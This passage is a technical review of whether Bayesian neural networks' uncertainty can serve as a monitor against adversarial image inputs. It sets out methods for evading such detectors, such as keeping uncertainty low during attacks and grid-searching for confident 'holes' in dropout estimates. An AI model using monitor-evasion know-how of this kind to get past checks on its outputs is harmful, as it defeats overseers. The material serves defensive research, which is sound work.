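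A more serious gap is that the size of a ball depends only on the model, not on the true labels. Suppose a model is confident within 0.4 of a training point x on the inner sphere. The ball around x then contains 1.3x, a real input on the outer sphere. If the augmented training set does not include 1.3x, the model can confidently assign it to the inner sphere and still satisfy every condition. The proof treats this prediction as correct because it matches the class of x, the centre of the ball. The theorem therefore rules out confident errors on the manifold only if the augmented set includes all real inputs, or if the balls are small enough to contain no real input of the other class.

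### Invariance and coverage

Complete invariance is easy to specify on the spheres. Rotations take one training point to every point on its sphere, so a rotation-invariant model needs only two training points, one from each sphere. Its augmented training set is then the whole data manifold.

Without the invariance, the model can stay safe only by keeping its balls small. A ball around an inner training point reaches the outer sphere at a radius of 0.3. In 500 dimensions, a ball of that size covers less than 10⁻²⁵⁰ of the inner sphere, so even 50 million training points would leave practically all of it uncovered. The model would abstain on almost every new point, so a monitor built on it would have almost no coverage.

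Gal and Smith compare several kinds of model on the spheres, all with finite training sets. The table gives their conclusions, which they reached by argument rather than experiment, under the assumption that the balls are small enough.

| Model | Confident errors on the spheres | Confident answers far from the spheres | New points on the spheres accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Most |
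| Ordinary network, rotation-invariant | None | Possible | All |
| Ideal Bayesian network | None | None | Almost none |
| Ideal Bayesian network, rotation-invariant | None | None | All |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance limit | None | None | Almost none |

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training point and abstains if that point is too far away. It is as safe as the ideal Bayesian network without invariance, and it loses as much coverage. This shows that "safe" means little when a model may reject nearly everything. Measuring distance between features that already ignore rotation would restore its coverage.

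Nobody can list the invariances for photographs. Gal and Smith accept that invariances are very difficult to define for real data, and Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, say it is unclear how to check the condition in practice. Gal and Smith instead judge coverage by test error. They show that a model with zero expected error on unambiguous data must share the data's invariances almost everywhere, and they point to a dropout network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST. But no finite test can establish zero expected error, as the network on the spheres showed.

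The other assumptions about the fit matter less. A softmax output never reaches exactly 0 or 1, but the proof only requires it to pass the confidence threshold. Ambiguity is harder to avoid, because handwriting can change gradually from a 1 into a 7, and a continuous model must output p = 0.5 somewhere along the way, on inputs that could really occur. Gal and Smith say the proof can be adapted to such data by replacing entropy with mutual information.

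### What the theorem implies for an attacker on the manifold

If a model meets all the conditions and its augmented set includes every real input, an attacker who stays on the manifold never leaves the balls. The model is therefore confident on every input the attacker can use, and the monitor accepts them all. The attacker fails because the model's answers to these inputs are right, and uncertainty protects the model only against inputs off the manifold.

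Gal and Smith use this to explain the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found on the spheres. They conclude that once a model captures the relevant invariances, adversarial examples can exist only where data density is low. That is true, but the premise assumes nearly all of the conclusion. A model that fits the fully augmented training set already classifies the whole manifold correctly, which is the goal of any defence against on-manifold attacks.

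Real models fall short of this ideal, and an attacker looks for inputs where they do. If the model has learned nothing about such inputs and its uncertainty is good, the ensemble members disagree and the monitor rejects the input. If the model has generalised wrongly, the members may agree on the wrong answer, as they did in Bekasov and Murray's bootstrap ensemble. The theorem gives no estimate of how often each happens.

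Bortolussi and colleagues later proved a result that also treats directions along the manifold and directions off it separately. If a network has zero loss over the whole manifold, the loss does not change along it, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves off the manifold. Different networks that fit the data equally well can have opposite gradients in these outward directions. In an infinitely wide Bayesian network, the outward gradients average to zero if the manifold is a flat subspace. The researchers checked this on a regression problem whose data lay on a line. For networks with 512 hidden units, the average gradient off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 with HMC, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 with ordinary training.

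Their guarantee requires exact Bayesian inference and covers only attacks that use gradients. It describes the slope at real inputs but does not show that uncertainty is high farther from them, which is a condition of Gal and Smith's theorem.

### Whether uncertainty rises away from the data

Gal and Smith acknowledge that their uncertainty condition cannot hold for every architecture. Their best theoretical support comes from Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that define distributions over functions and often allow exact inference. A Gaussian process has a kernel, which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are assumed to be related. With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this relation weakens as the inputs get farther apart, so uncertainty far from the data returns to its level before training. A very wide network with sine activations behaves like a Gaussian process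 with this kernel. For the more common ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, Gal and Smith rely on earlier experiments.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference does not have this property in general. Their thought experiment has only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. A few observations identify the right one, and all epistemic uncertainty then disappears, even in regions with no data. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but the prior still determines how much the functions that fit the data disagree away from it.

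D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible, to separate the effect of the prior from that of approximate inference. Uncertainty behaved roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the data's density with the RBF kernel, but not with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. Networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns under HMC. In a test on pairs of MNIST digits, the exact ReLU model was much less certain about the test digit with the highest uncertainty than about the picture of clothing with the lowest. This shows that the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates digits from clothing perfectly, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless for telling them apart.

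D'Angelo and Henning also found that building knowledge of the data's structure into a model can reduce its uncertainty where there are no data. They fitted a periodic function observed over a limited range. A prior restricted to periodic functions gave a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, but the model then stayed confident outside the range. The theorem requires both built-in structure and uncertainty away from the data, and this example shows that the two can conflict. They don't always conflict, since a rotation-invariant model of the spheres can still be uncertain about a point of radius 1.15. But for photographs, a designer would have to find structure that extends the model's confidence to all real images and to nothing else.

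Other tests of HMC gave mixed results. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) trained networks on the middle of a wavy curve and tested them on either side. The HMC networks were very overconfident outside the training range, and their uncertainty intervals almost never contained the true curve. Poor sampling may be partly the cause, since Sheinkman and Wade suspect that HMC did not explore the possible weights properly even in an easier version of the task. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), an HMC network trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images better than deep ensembles did. It was competitive with ODIN, a method designed for such detection, on images similar to CIFAR-10, but worse on photographs of house numbers, which should have been easier to recognise as unfamiliar.

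### Manifold MNIST

Gal and Smith tested the link between uncertainty and density on images they generated. They trained a generative model with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST and kept the latent positions of the digits 0, 1 and 4. They placed a small Gaussian bump on each position and summed the bumps to get an exact formula for the density of each class. They then drew 5,000 positions from this density and decoded them into images. In the resulting training set, Manifold MNIST, every image has a known density. The dataset breaks the theorem's condition on ambiguity because its classes blend into one another.

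The researchers first attacked an ordinary network by changing pixels along the gradient. As the attack proceeded, the density of the images and the network's accuracy both fell, even while the images still looked like the original digits. The attack could leave the manifold, so this result does not rule out errors on the manifold.

They then laid an evenly spaced grid over the latent space, decoded each grid point and measured its mutual information under an HMC network. Uncertainty was low where density was high and rose as density fell. This is good evidence for the uncertainty condition in a small case, but weaker evidence about high-dimensional manifolds. This manifold has only two dimensions, and Gilmer and colleagues found no errors on the spheres in up to about 60 dimensions.

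In the last test, Gal and Smith used the pixel attack that had won a 2017 competition. As a control, they also added random noise of the same size. The table, from Gal and Smith, shows how often each changed the predicted label, together with the average predictive entropy.

| Maximum perturbation | Network | Attack success | Noise success | Entropy under attack | Entropy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
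| 0.1 | HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack was barely more effective than noise against the HMC network. But that network was also more sensitive to noise than the ordinary network, with random noise of size 0.2 changing 23% of the HMC network's labels and only 3% of the ordinary network's.

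The bottom row is the most worrying for a monitor. The larger attack fooled the ordinary network on 97% of images and left it with an average entropy of 0.03, lower than under random noise, so most of these errors would pass an entropy threshold. The HMC network's average entropy rose under attack, so a monitor would probably catch many of its errors, but it would also reject many images that were merely noisy. The averages do not show how uncertain the HMC network was on the 14% or 32% of images where the attack succeeded.

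The attack on the HMC network may also have been too weak. At each step, Gal and Smith drew a single new network and followed its gradient, although they were attacking the average prediction of many networks. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, recommend attacking the averaged prediction directly, and they fooled HMC networks this way.

### Holes in dropout uncertainty

Because HMC is slow, Gal and Smith repeated the comparison with dropout sampling on the original MNIST digits. Dropout and HMC gave high uncertainty in broadly the same parts of the latent space. But dropout had "holes", places far from any training digit where its mutual information fell to zero but HMC's did not. A monitor using dropout would accept whatever the network predicted in these holes.

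An attacker can find the holes without gradients or access to the weights:

1. Encode a collection of images as positions in a two-dimensional latent space.
2. Lay a grid over that space, decode each grid point into an image and ask the model how uncertain it is.
3. Keep the points with low uncertainty and sort them by distance from the nearest training image.
4. Use the decoded images that are farthest away.

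Gal and Smith counted an attempt as successful if the network gave the resulting image a probability above 0.9. The grid search succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard gradient attack. They warn that the sample was small (15 generated images), so the difference is two or three images. This is poor evidence that one attack is better than the other, but the experiment does show that the holes exist and that an attacker can find them by querying the network for confidence scores.

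Although a decoder produced these images, they are not on the data manifold, because the search picks the latent positions farthest from the training data. They are "garbage" images with no correct label, so they show uncertainty failing in the region where the theorem relies on it. A grid search is also practical only in a few dimensions. With 100 values per axis, two dimensions need 10,000 queries and ten need 10²⁰.

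Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes in the uncertainty estimates. Two networks are less likely to be confident about the same meaningless image, so their disagreement restores some of the missing uncertainty. An ensemble of networks without dropout had larger holes. Against the competition-winning attack on MNIST, four dropout networks reduced the success rate from 37% to 26% at a perturbation of 0.1, and from 91% to 79% at 0.175.

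Gal and Smith also tested an ensemble of five dropout networks on photographs of cats and dogs, using mutual information to detect attacked images. They measured the chance that an attacked image would have a higher uncertainty score than an unattacked one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. This chance rose from 63% with one network to 77% with five. Among attacks that had fooled the network, it rose from 61% to 74%, so even with the ensemble, the unattacked image had the higher score in about a quarter of comparisons.

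## Bayesian networks as detectors of adversarial inputs

Gal and Smith's cats-and-dogs test used uncertainty to detect tampered inputs. Other researchers had proposed such detectors since 2017, and several later papers treated it as well known that Bayesian networks resist attack. But attackers have since produced inputs that a Bayesian network gets wrong with more certainty than it has about ordinary images.

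### The dropout detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. They reasoned that moving an image along the manifold can change what it shows, so an attack that leaves the image looking unchanged to a person must have pushed it off the manifold. That conclusion doesn't follow, because rotating a letter can move its image along the manifold without changing its label, but the assumption gave them a reason to look for high uncertainty.

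Their detector runs an image through a dropout network 50 times and measures the variance of the outputs. It also estimates density by comparing the activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. A logistic regression combines the two measures. Given one attacked and one unattacked image, the detector rated the attacked one more suspicious 92.6% of the time on MNIST and 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10. The unattacked images in both tests included noisy ones.

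One iterated attack had two versions. The first stopped as soon as the label changed, and the second continued well past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised the dropout uncertainty of 83.4% of the images, but the second raised it for only 4.0%. A monitor using dropout uncertainty alone would therefore have rated nearly all of the second version's images at least as reliable as the originals. The combined detector still separated these images well from unattacked ones, probably because the attack lowered the estimated density of 98.8% of them.

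Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, extended the idea to four Bayesian methods on MNIST, including dropout. Mutual information, predictive entropy and the number of disagreeing ensemble members all rose with the strength of the attack, much as they did under random noise. The researchers concluded that such measures could be used to build a detector. They tested only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error and has no further steps to build up confidence in the wrong class.

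### Entropy or mutual information

Smith and Gal asked which measure of uncertainty a detector should use. They blended each of 3,000 pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes one digit on the other, which gives an image unlike any in the training data. Averaging their positions in a latent space instead gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information was high mainly for the superimposed digits.

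They also explained why the variance used by Feinman and colleagues had worked. The first term in a series expansion of mutual information is the variance of the ensemble's probabilities multiplied by a constant, so the dropout detector had been measuring something close to epistemic uncertainty.

In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, an iterated attack changed each colour value by at most 5 out of 255. Attacked images had higher mutual information than unattacked ones in 73% of comparisons, but higher entropy in only 7%. A monitor that used entropy would usually have ranked the attacked images as less suspicious, although Smith and Gal expected entropy to rise off the manifold. They attributed this result to the many photographs that were ambiguous to the network and had high entropy before any attack.

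Smith and Gal did not present dropout as a convincing defence. They blamed its failures on crude approximation, particularly the holes in its uncertainty estimates, and expected better inference to make models harder to fool. If they were right, HMC should do much better than dropout.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can design the attack to evade it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten detectors this way, including the dropout detector. The dropout detector caught 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack ignored it, and it still caught 60% under their first adaptive attack.

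Dropout uncertainty is low when the network gives the same answer whichever units are switched off. In the successful version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner therefore drew a set of fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and searched for one change to the image that made all of them assign it the same wrong class. This worked 98% of the time.

The detector did force the attack to make larger changes to the images. They were about 1.8 times as large on MNIST, where they became almost visible, and five times as large on CIFAR-10, where they remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". The density measure did worse on CIFAR-10, where the attacked image had a higher estimated density than the original in 80% of cases.

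Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem. For an input x and a classifier f with two classes, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces a high-confidence, low-uncertainty example:

minimise ‖δ‖₂

subject to confidence(f(x + δ)) > 0.95

and uncertainty(f(x + δ)) ≤ uncertainty(f(x))

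The first constraint requires the model to assign a probability above 0.95 to the wrong class. The second requires the model's uncertainty on the altered input to be no higher than on the original, so any uncertainty threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered version. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the monitor's threshold.

A Bayesian network's uncertainty changes too abruptly for this search to work well, so Grosse and colleagues attacked Gaussian process classifiers, whose outputs are smoother. They used a spam dataset and four pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The attack changed the classifier's prediction every time, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

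Keeping the uncertainty low required very little extra change to the inputs. For telling 3s from 8s, the average change was 0.029 with the confidence constraint alone and 0.030 with the uncertainty constraint added. For 1s and 9s, it was 0.053 in both cases.

A separately trained Bayesian network misclassified many of the same inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, its uncertainty was generally high when it misclassified images made by attacking an ordinary network. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare inputs on one Bayesian model and use them against another. The experiment shows that such transfer happens but not how often a monitor would fail, because the transfer results are histograms without success rates and the Gaussian processes were fitted to only 750 examples.

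### HMC and three approximations

Feng and colleagues tested whether better inference solves the problem. They compared HMC with dropout and two forms of variational inference. Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) fits an independent distribution to each weight. Function-space variational inference (FSVI) works with the functions the network computes, and was then the state of the art for uncertainty on images. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but HMC was too slow for the larger network used on CIFAR-10.

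The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). At each of 40 steps, it averages the predictions of ten networks drawn from the ensemble and moves the image in the direction that most increases the error of that average. If the image moves too far from the original, the attack pulls it back within the limit. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A second attack, PGD+, adds 40 steps that lower the predictive entropy within the same limit.

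The researchers tested the models on three tasks. The first was to classify attacked images. The second was to detect attacked images in a test set where half the images had been attacked. The third was to detect unfamiliar images, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier, after an attack had lowered the network's uncertainty about them.

The score for both detection tasks is the accuracy on accepted images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attacked image is misclassified, random rejection scores about 50. Feng and colleagues give the best and worst possible scores as 87.5 and 12.5, but these would be correct only if accuracy changed linearly with the rejection rate. It actually follows a curve, which gives limits of about 85 and 15. The table gives Feng and colleagues' results in per cent.

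| Data | Inference | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Detecting attacks, PGD | Detecting attacks, PGD+ | Detecting unfamiliar images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| MNIST | PSVI | 99.2 | 0.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 99.3 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 92.3 | 6.7 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 45.1 |
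| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 93.0 | 5.4 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 21.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PSVI | 92.6 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FSVI | 92.6 | 5.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 94.1 | 4.2 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 94.8 | 5.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 93.5 | 5.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 15.2 |

Accuracy collapsed for every method, and ordinary networks did about equally badly (1.1% on MNIST, 8.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10).

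In the detection tests, PGD defeated detection for all the approximate methods even though it targeted only accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adding the steps against uncertainty made little difference. With 40 steps, PGD keeps increasing the probability of the wrong class after the label has changed, which lowers entropy. A score near 20 means that the network was usually more certain about the attacked images than the clean ones. A stricter threshold would then remove correct answers first and raise the error rate among the accepted images.

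FGSM was much less successful, with detection scores between 62 and 89. Attacked images had higher uncertainty than unattacked ones, as Rawat and colleagues had also found with FGSM.

HMC was the most resistant method. Its detection scores on MNIST were above 60, so its uncertainty still helped somewhat to identify attacked images, but on Fashion-MNIST it did no better than random rejection. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues mention 10,000 images and 100 retained sets of weights when describing its training. A longer run might represent the Bayesian distribution more accurately, and they leave open how larger HMC networks would perform.

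### Errors in the earlier experiments

Feng and colleagues also examined the code behind earlier positive results, and in every case the researchers had applied the softmax twice. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw logits and applies another one. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 1 into e/(e + 9) ≈ 0.23. This flattens the differences between classes and weakens the attack.

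Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment had two further errors. Its control group included images with random noise, but the code clipped their colour values to between 0 and 1, when the values ran from 0 to 255. That removed most of the information and left the noisy images very similar, with very low mutual information, so the attacked images looked uncertain by comparison. The code also left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so its output for each image depended on the other images in the batch. Since the experiment processed unattacked, attacked and noisy images separately, the network could pick up differences between the groups that would not exist in use.

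With these errors corrected, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine Gal and Smith's similar test of dropout ensembles, so it is unclear whether that test's figures have the same problem.

The largest correction was to results from Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues, who had reported that HMC networks kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD. Feng and colleagues measured 2.2%. For variational inference, they measured 0.07% instead of the reported 93.8%. The original code averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's error. The networks also had such large logits that many gradients were exactly zero, so Feng and colleagues scaled the logits down to find the adversarial images, then tested those images on the unscaled networks.

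Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks robust. Their code attacked a single randomly drawn network instead of the ensemble and used a step size thousands of times larger than the permitted change. With changes limited to 0.16 on MNIST, correcting the evaluation reduced accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

These mistakes are easy to miss because a broken attack and a robust model both produce high accuracy. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that gradients do not vanish and raising the limit on the size of the change until the model fails. If the model stays accurate even under very large changes, the attack is probably at fault.

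### The defenders' replies

This criticism weakened the defenders' experimental results more than their theory. Feng and colleagues explicitly accept Bortolussi and colleagues' result that outward gradients cancel in an infinitely wide Bayesian network, but question whether it explains anything observed in real networks.

This cancellation holds with any number of training examples. Removing the gradient along the manifold as well generally requires unlimited data.

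Even the outward cancellation holds only on average, so an ensemble of practical size may retain a small outward gradient. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one if its signs are informative. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the theory to explain why Bekasov and Murray's bootstrap ensemble failed on the spheres. Resampling the training data makes the members differ along the manifold, but the cancellation requires them to differ in outward directions.

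In their experiments, an HMC network resisted 86% of PGD attacks on MNIST, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. These figures do not directly contradict those of Feng and colleagues, who used a perturbation limit of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Their attack, as described, also averages the gradients of individual networks, which Feng and colleagues consider weaker. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller limits and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks, though accuracy at those limits varied considerably with the training settings.

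Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian networks still give correct answers under attack. There is little dispute about detection, since even Bortolussi and colleagues write that suitable attacks easily fool uncertainty-based detectors.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes Bayesian robustness as "still under foundational debates" and presents a more general attack method. The attacker chooses a target prediction, such as 99% for a wrong class, and the attack searches within a distance limit for the input whose averaged prediction comes closest to it. The method needs only samples from the model's predictions and their gradients, so it works with both MCMC and variational inference.

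*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) defends variational networks by training them against a model of the attacker, rather than relying on Bayesian inference alone. The modeled attacker might, for example, take a single PGD step and add random noise. The paper's tests include PGD+ and an attack that tries to raise entropy. Feng and colleagues also recommend adversarial training, which they regard as the only approach that has held up empirically against attacks of standard strength. They warn that earlier versions for Bayesian networks departed from proper Bayesian inference and measured only accuracy, so such training may make answers more robust without making uncertainty more reliable.

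*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) still recommends dropout uncertainty for flagging anomalous inputs, reporting that it rose sharply when FGSM, PGD and another iterated attack changed photographs of faces. Feng and colleagues found the opposite for PGD, possibly because the attacks in the two studies went different distances past the decision boundary. In Feinman and colleagues' experiments, that distance was enough to reverse the effect. All three attacks aim only to reduce accuracy, so the result provides no evidence about an attacker who also lowers the uncertainty.

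### Norm bounds and the manifold

All of these attacks limit or minimise the size of the change to the input, and none requires the result to stay on the data manifold. They show that adversarial inputs do not always make a Bayesian network uncertain, but they do not test an attacker who can use only realistic inputs.

The argument for detection assumed that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold and that models are uncertain there. A confident adversarial image shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The test with unfamiliar images is more informative, because a picture of a shoe is not a handwritten digit and a small change does not make it one. After PGD, the FSVI network was more certain about nearly all such pictures than about real digits. The network was therefore confident off the manifold, which contradicts the second assumption.

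The attacked digits were probably also off the manifold, because PGD could change background pixels that are almost always blank in real digits. Better uncertainty estimates far from the data might catch such images, but not realistic inputs that the network has learned to misclassify. The cancellation of outward gradients has the same limitation, because with finite data an attacker may still be able to follow a gradient along the manifold.

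## Image attacks confined to a learned manifold, and unaltered photographs

To follow a gradient along the manifold, an attacker must know which directions stay on it. For real images, Stutz and colleagues took those directions from generative models and found misclassified images on every learned manifold they tried. An attacker can also skip the generative model and search real photographs for ones that a network misclassifies.

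### The latent-space attack

In symbols, Stutz and colleagues' definition of an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ for an image x with label y is

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

where f is the classifier and p is the true distribution of the data.

The attack encodes x as a latent position z and looks for a small shift ζ that makes the network as wrong as possible about the decoded image:

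maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every latent coordinate i

The decoder, dec, was trained only on images of class y. The search takes up to 40 gradient steps from each of five random starting points.

The researchers attacked networks trained on four datasets: their own synthetic letters, EMNIST's handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST's clothing, and CelebA's celebrity faces, which the network had to label male or female. The program that draws the synthetic letters serves as their decoder, so their manifold is exact. For the other datasets, the researchers trained an encoder and decoder together with a third network trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones. The attacks mostly made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

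Keeping the true label fixed was difficult. When Stutz and colleagues used one generative model for all classes, they cut the limit on changes to each latent coordinate from 0.3 to 0.1, and some altered images still crossed into another class. Using a separate decoder for each class reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A decoder trained on 5s might produce an image that is more likely to be a 6, and uncertainty about such an image is appropriate.

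### How ordinary attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also measured how far a norm-bounded attack moves an image off the manifold. For each attacked letter, they searched for the nearest image that the drawing program could have produced with the same letter and typeface. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved it nearly at right angles to the manifold.

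EMNIST was not generated by a program, so they approximated the manifold near each image with a flat surface that passes through the image and is spanned by the directions to its 50 nearest neighbours. Attacked images were again almost as far from this surface as from the original images. Images from the latent-space attack were closer to the surface.

The right angle is not very surprising, because almost any direction in pixel space leads off a low-dimensional manifold. With EMNIST's 784 pixels and a 50-dimensional manifold, even random noise would move an image off the manifold by about 97% of the noise's length. The measurements show that the attack made little use of directions along the manifold, as expected of any change not designed to follow it.

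Stutz and colleagues offer the same explanation as Bortolussi and colleagues: if the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient must point away from the manifold. But the loss can't be constant between a correctly classified image and an on-manifold error.

A monitor can't use these distances to detect attacks, because calculating them requires the unaltered image, which only the attacker has. Some defences instead project every input onto a learned manifold before classifying it.

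### On-manifold errors as generalisation errors

Stutz and colleagues argue that an on-manifold adversarial example is an ordinary generalisation error, because it is an input that could occur and the network gets wrong. To test this, they trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each size. As the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, while the ordinary attack's success rate barely changed. They found the same pattern with several other architectures.

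The claim is right about what these errors are, but an attacker may still be able to find them when test error is low, as the spheres example showed. If on-manifold errors are ordinary errors, a monitor should reject them about as often as it rejects other mistakes, but an attacker can search for the ones the monitor accepts.

The link between test error and attack success was weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attributed this to the generative models, whose images were not close enough to the network's real mistakes. On CelebA, success still fell as test error fell, but most of the altered faces were not very realistic. Some of the "on-manifold" errors on these two datasets may therefore be caused by flaws in the decoder's images. A monitor with good estimates of epistemic uncertainty might catch these errors, since real data don't contain such flaws.

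The attacks succeeded far less often when the attacker had no access to the target network. When the researchers prepared images on one network and tested them on another, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less.

### Whether the errors are confident

These success rates are weak evidence about monitors, because the search stops as soon as the predicted label changes. Each step is only about a sixtieth of the limit on each latent coordinate, so most of the images probably end up just past the decision boundary, where a monitor would reject them.

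Stutz and colleagues also tried an attack by Carlini and Wagner whose objective favors a larger logit lead for the wrong class, up to a lead of 1.5. With two classes, a lead of 1.5 gives a confidence of 0.82. This attack succeeded less often, and they again reported only how often the label changed.

Malinin and Gales (2018) argue in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that any on-manifold error must lie near a decision boundary between classes. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the data are ambiguous. If they are right, a good model should be uncertain about the on-manifold inputs it gets wrong, and a monitor should reject them.

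A model's errors lie between its own class boundary and the true one. When the two boundaries are close together, every error is a borderline case, which seems to be what happened with Kindermans and Staats's curves, where the on-manifold errors also looked ambiguous to people. But an input can clearly belong to one class and still be deep inside the model's region for another if the boundaries are far apart. On the spheres, for example, Gilmer and colleagues found a slice where the network assigned the whole outer circle to the inner sphere.

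Even if the argument holds, the monitor has to use a measure that rises when an input is ambiguous between classes. Predictive entropy does, but mutual information stays low, and Malinin and Gales used mutual information in their main detectors. Such a detector could accept the borderline errors they describe.

Their own method, the Prior Network, produces a probability distribution over possible predictions in a single pass, so it needs no ensemble. They trained it to be certain about CIFAR-10 images and uncertain about images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. They trained a second version to be uncertain about images attacked with FGSM as well.

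An attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction and passed the uncertainty threshold. The threshold was set so that the attack success rate equalled the share of ordinary images rejected. Iterated attacks not designed to evade the detector succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary network and a dropout network. Their success rate peaked at about 80% against the first Prior Network and 15% against the second.

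Malinin and Gales then designed an attack to evade the detector by swapping the probabilities of the two leading classes. If a network gives "dog" 0.90 and "cat" 0.06, the attacker aims for 0.06 and 0.90 and leaves the other classes alone, which changes the answer but not the entropy. The attack produced the target class almost every time on the ordinary network, but only 45% and 40% of the time on the two Prior Networks, where it also took many more steps.

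This is a good result for a detector from 2018, although Malinin and Gales called for tests against stronger attacks. It doesn't test their argument about on-manifold errors, because every attack limited the size of its pixel changes without having to keep the image on the manifold.

The synthetic letters would be a good test of that argument. An experimenter could continue the latent-space search past the boundary to raise the probability of the wrong letter as far as possible. The drawing program records the true letter, and people could check that it is still easy to read. The experimenter would then count how many of these errors pass a threshold chosen on ordinary letters, using confidence, predictive entropy and mutual information in turn. If Malinin and Gales are right, few errors would pass, and people would struggle to read most of those that did. Many legible letters misread with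 a confidence of 0.99 would refute their argument. A latent-space search that minimises the network's uncertainty comes close to this experiment.

### Training on the borderline

Developers can also search for errors on the manifold and train on them. Stutz and colleagues did this by replacing training images with the nearby decoder outputs that the classifier handled worst. Accuracy rose substantially on the synthetic letters, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the manifold was harder to learn. The gain returned when they replaced the decoder with changes known to preserve the label, such as small shifts and rotations. They reported the effect on accuracy but not on confidence.

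Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, applied the idea to confidence. Their method, OMADA, works as follows:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder, together with a classifier that predicts the class from the latent position.
2. Start at the latent position of a training image and follow the gradient towards another class for 1,000 steps, with no limit on the total distance.
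3. Decode positions along this path. The images change gradually, for example from a 0 into a 1.
4. Label each image with the latent classifier's probabilities, so that an image halfway along might be labelled half "0" and half "1".
5. Train the final image classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images.

Stutz and colleagues' attack works only if the image's true label stays the same, but OMADA relies on changing it, because the classifier has to learn to assign low confidence to images between two classes.

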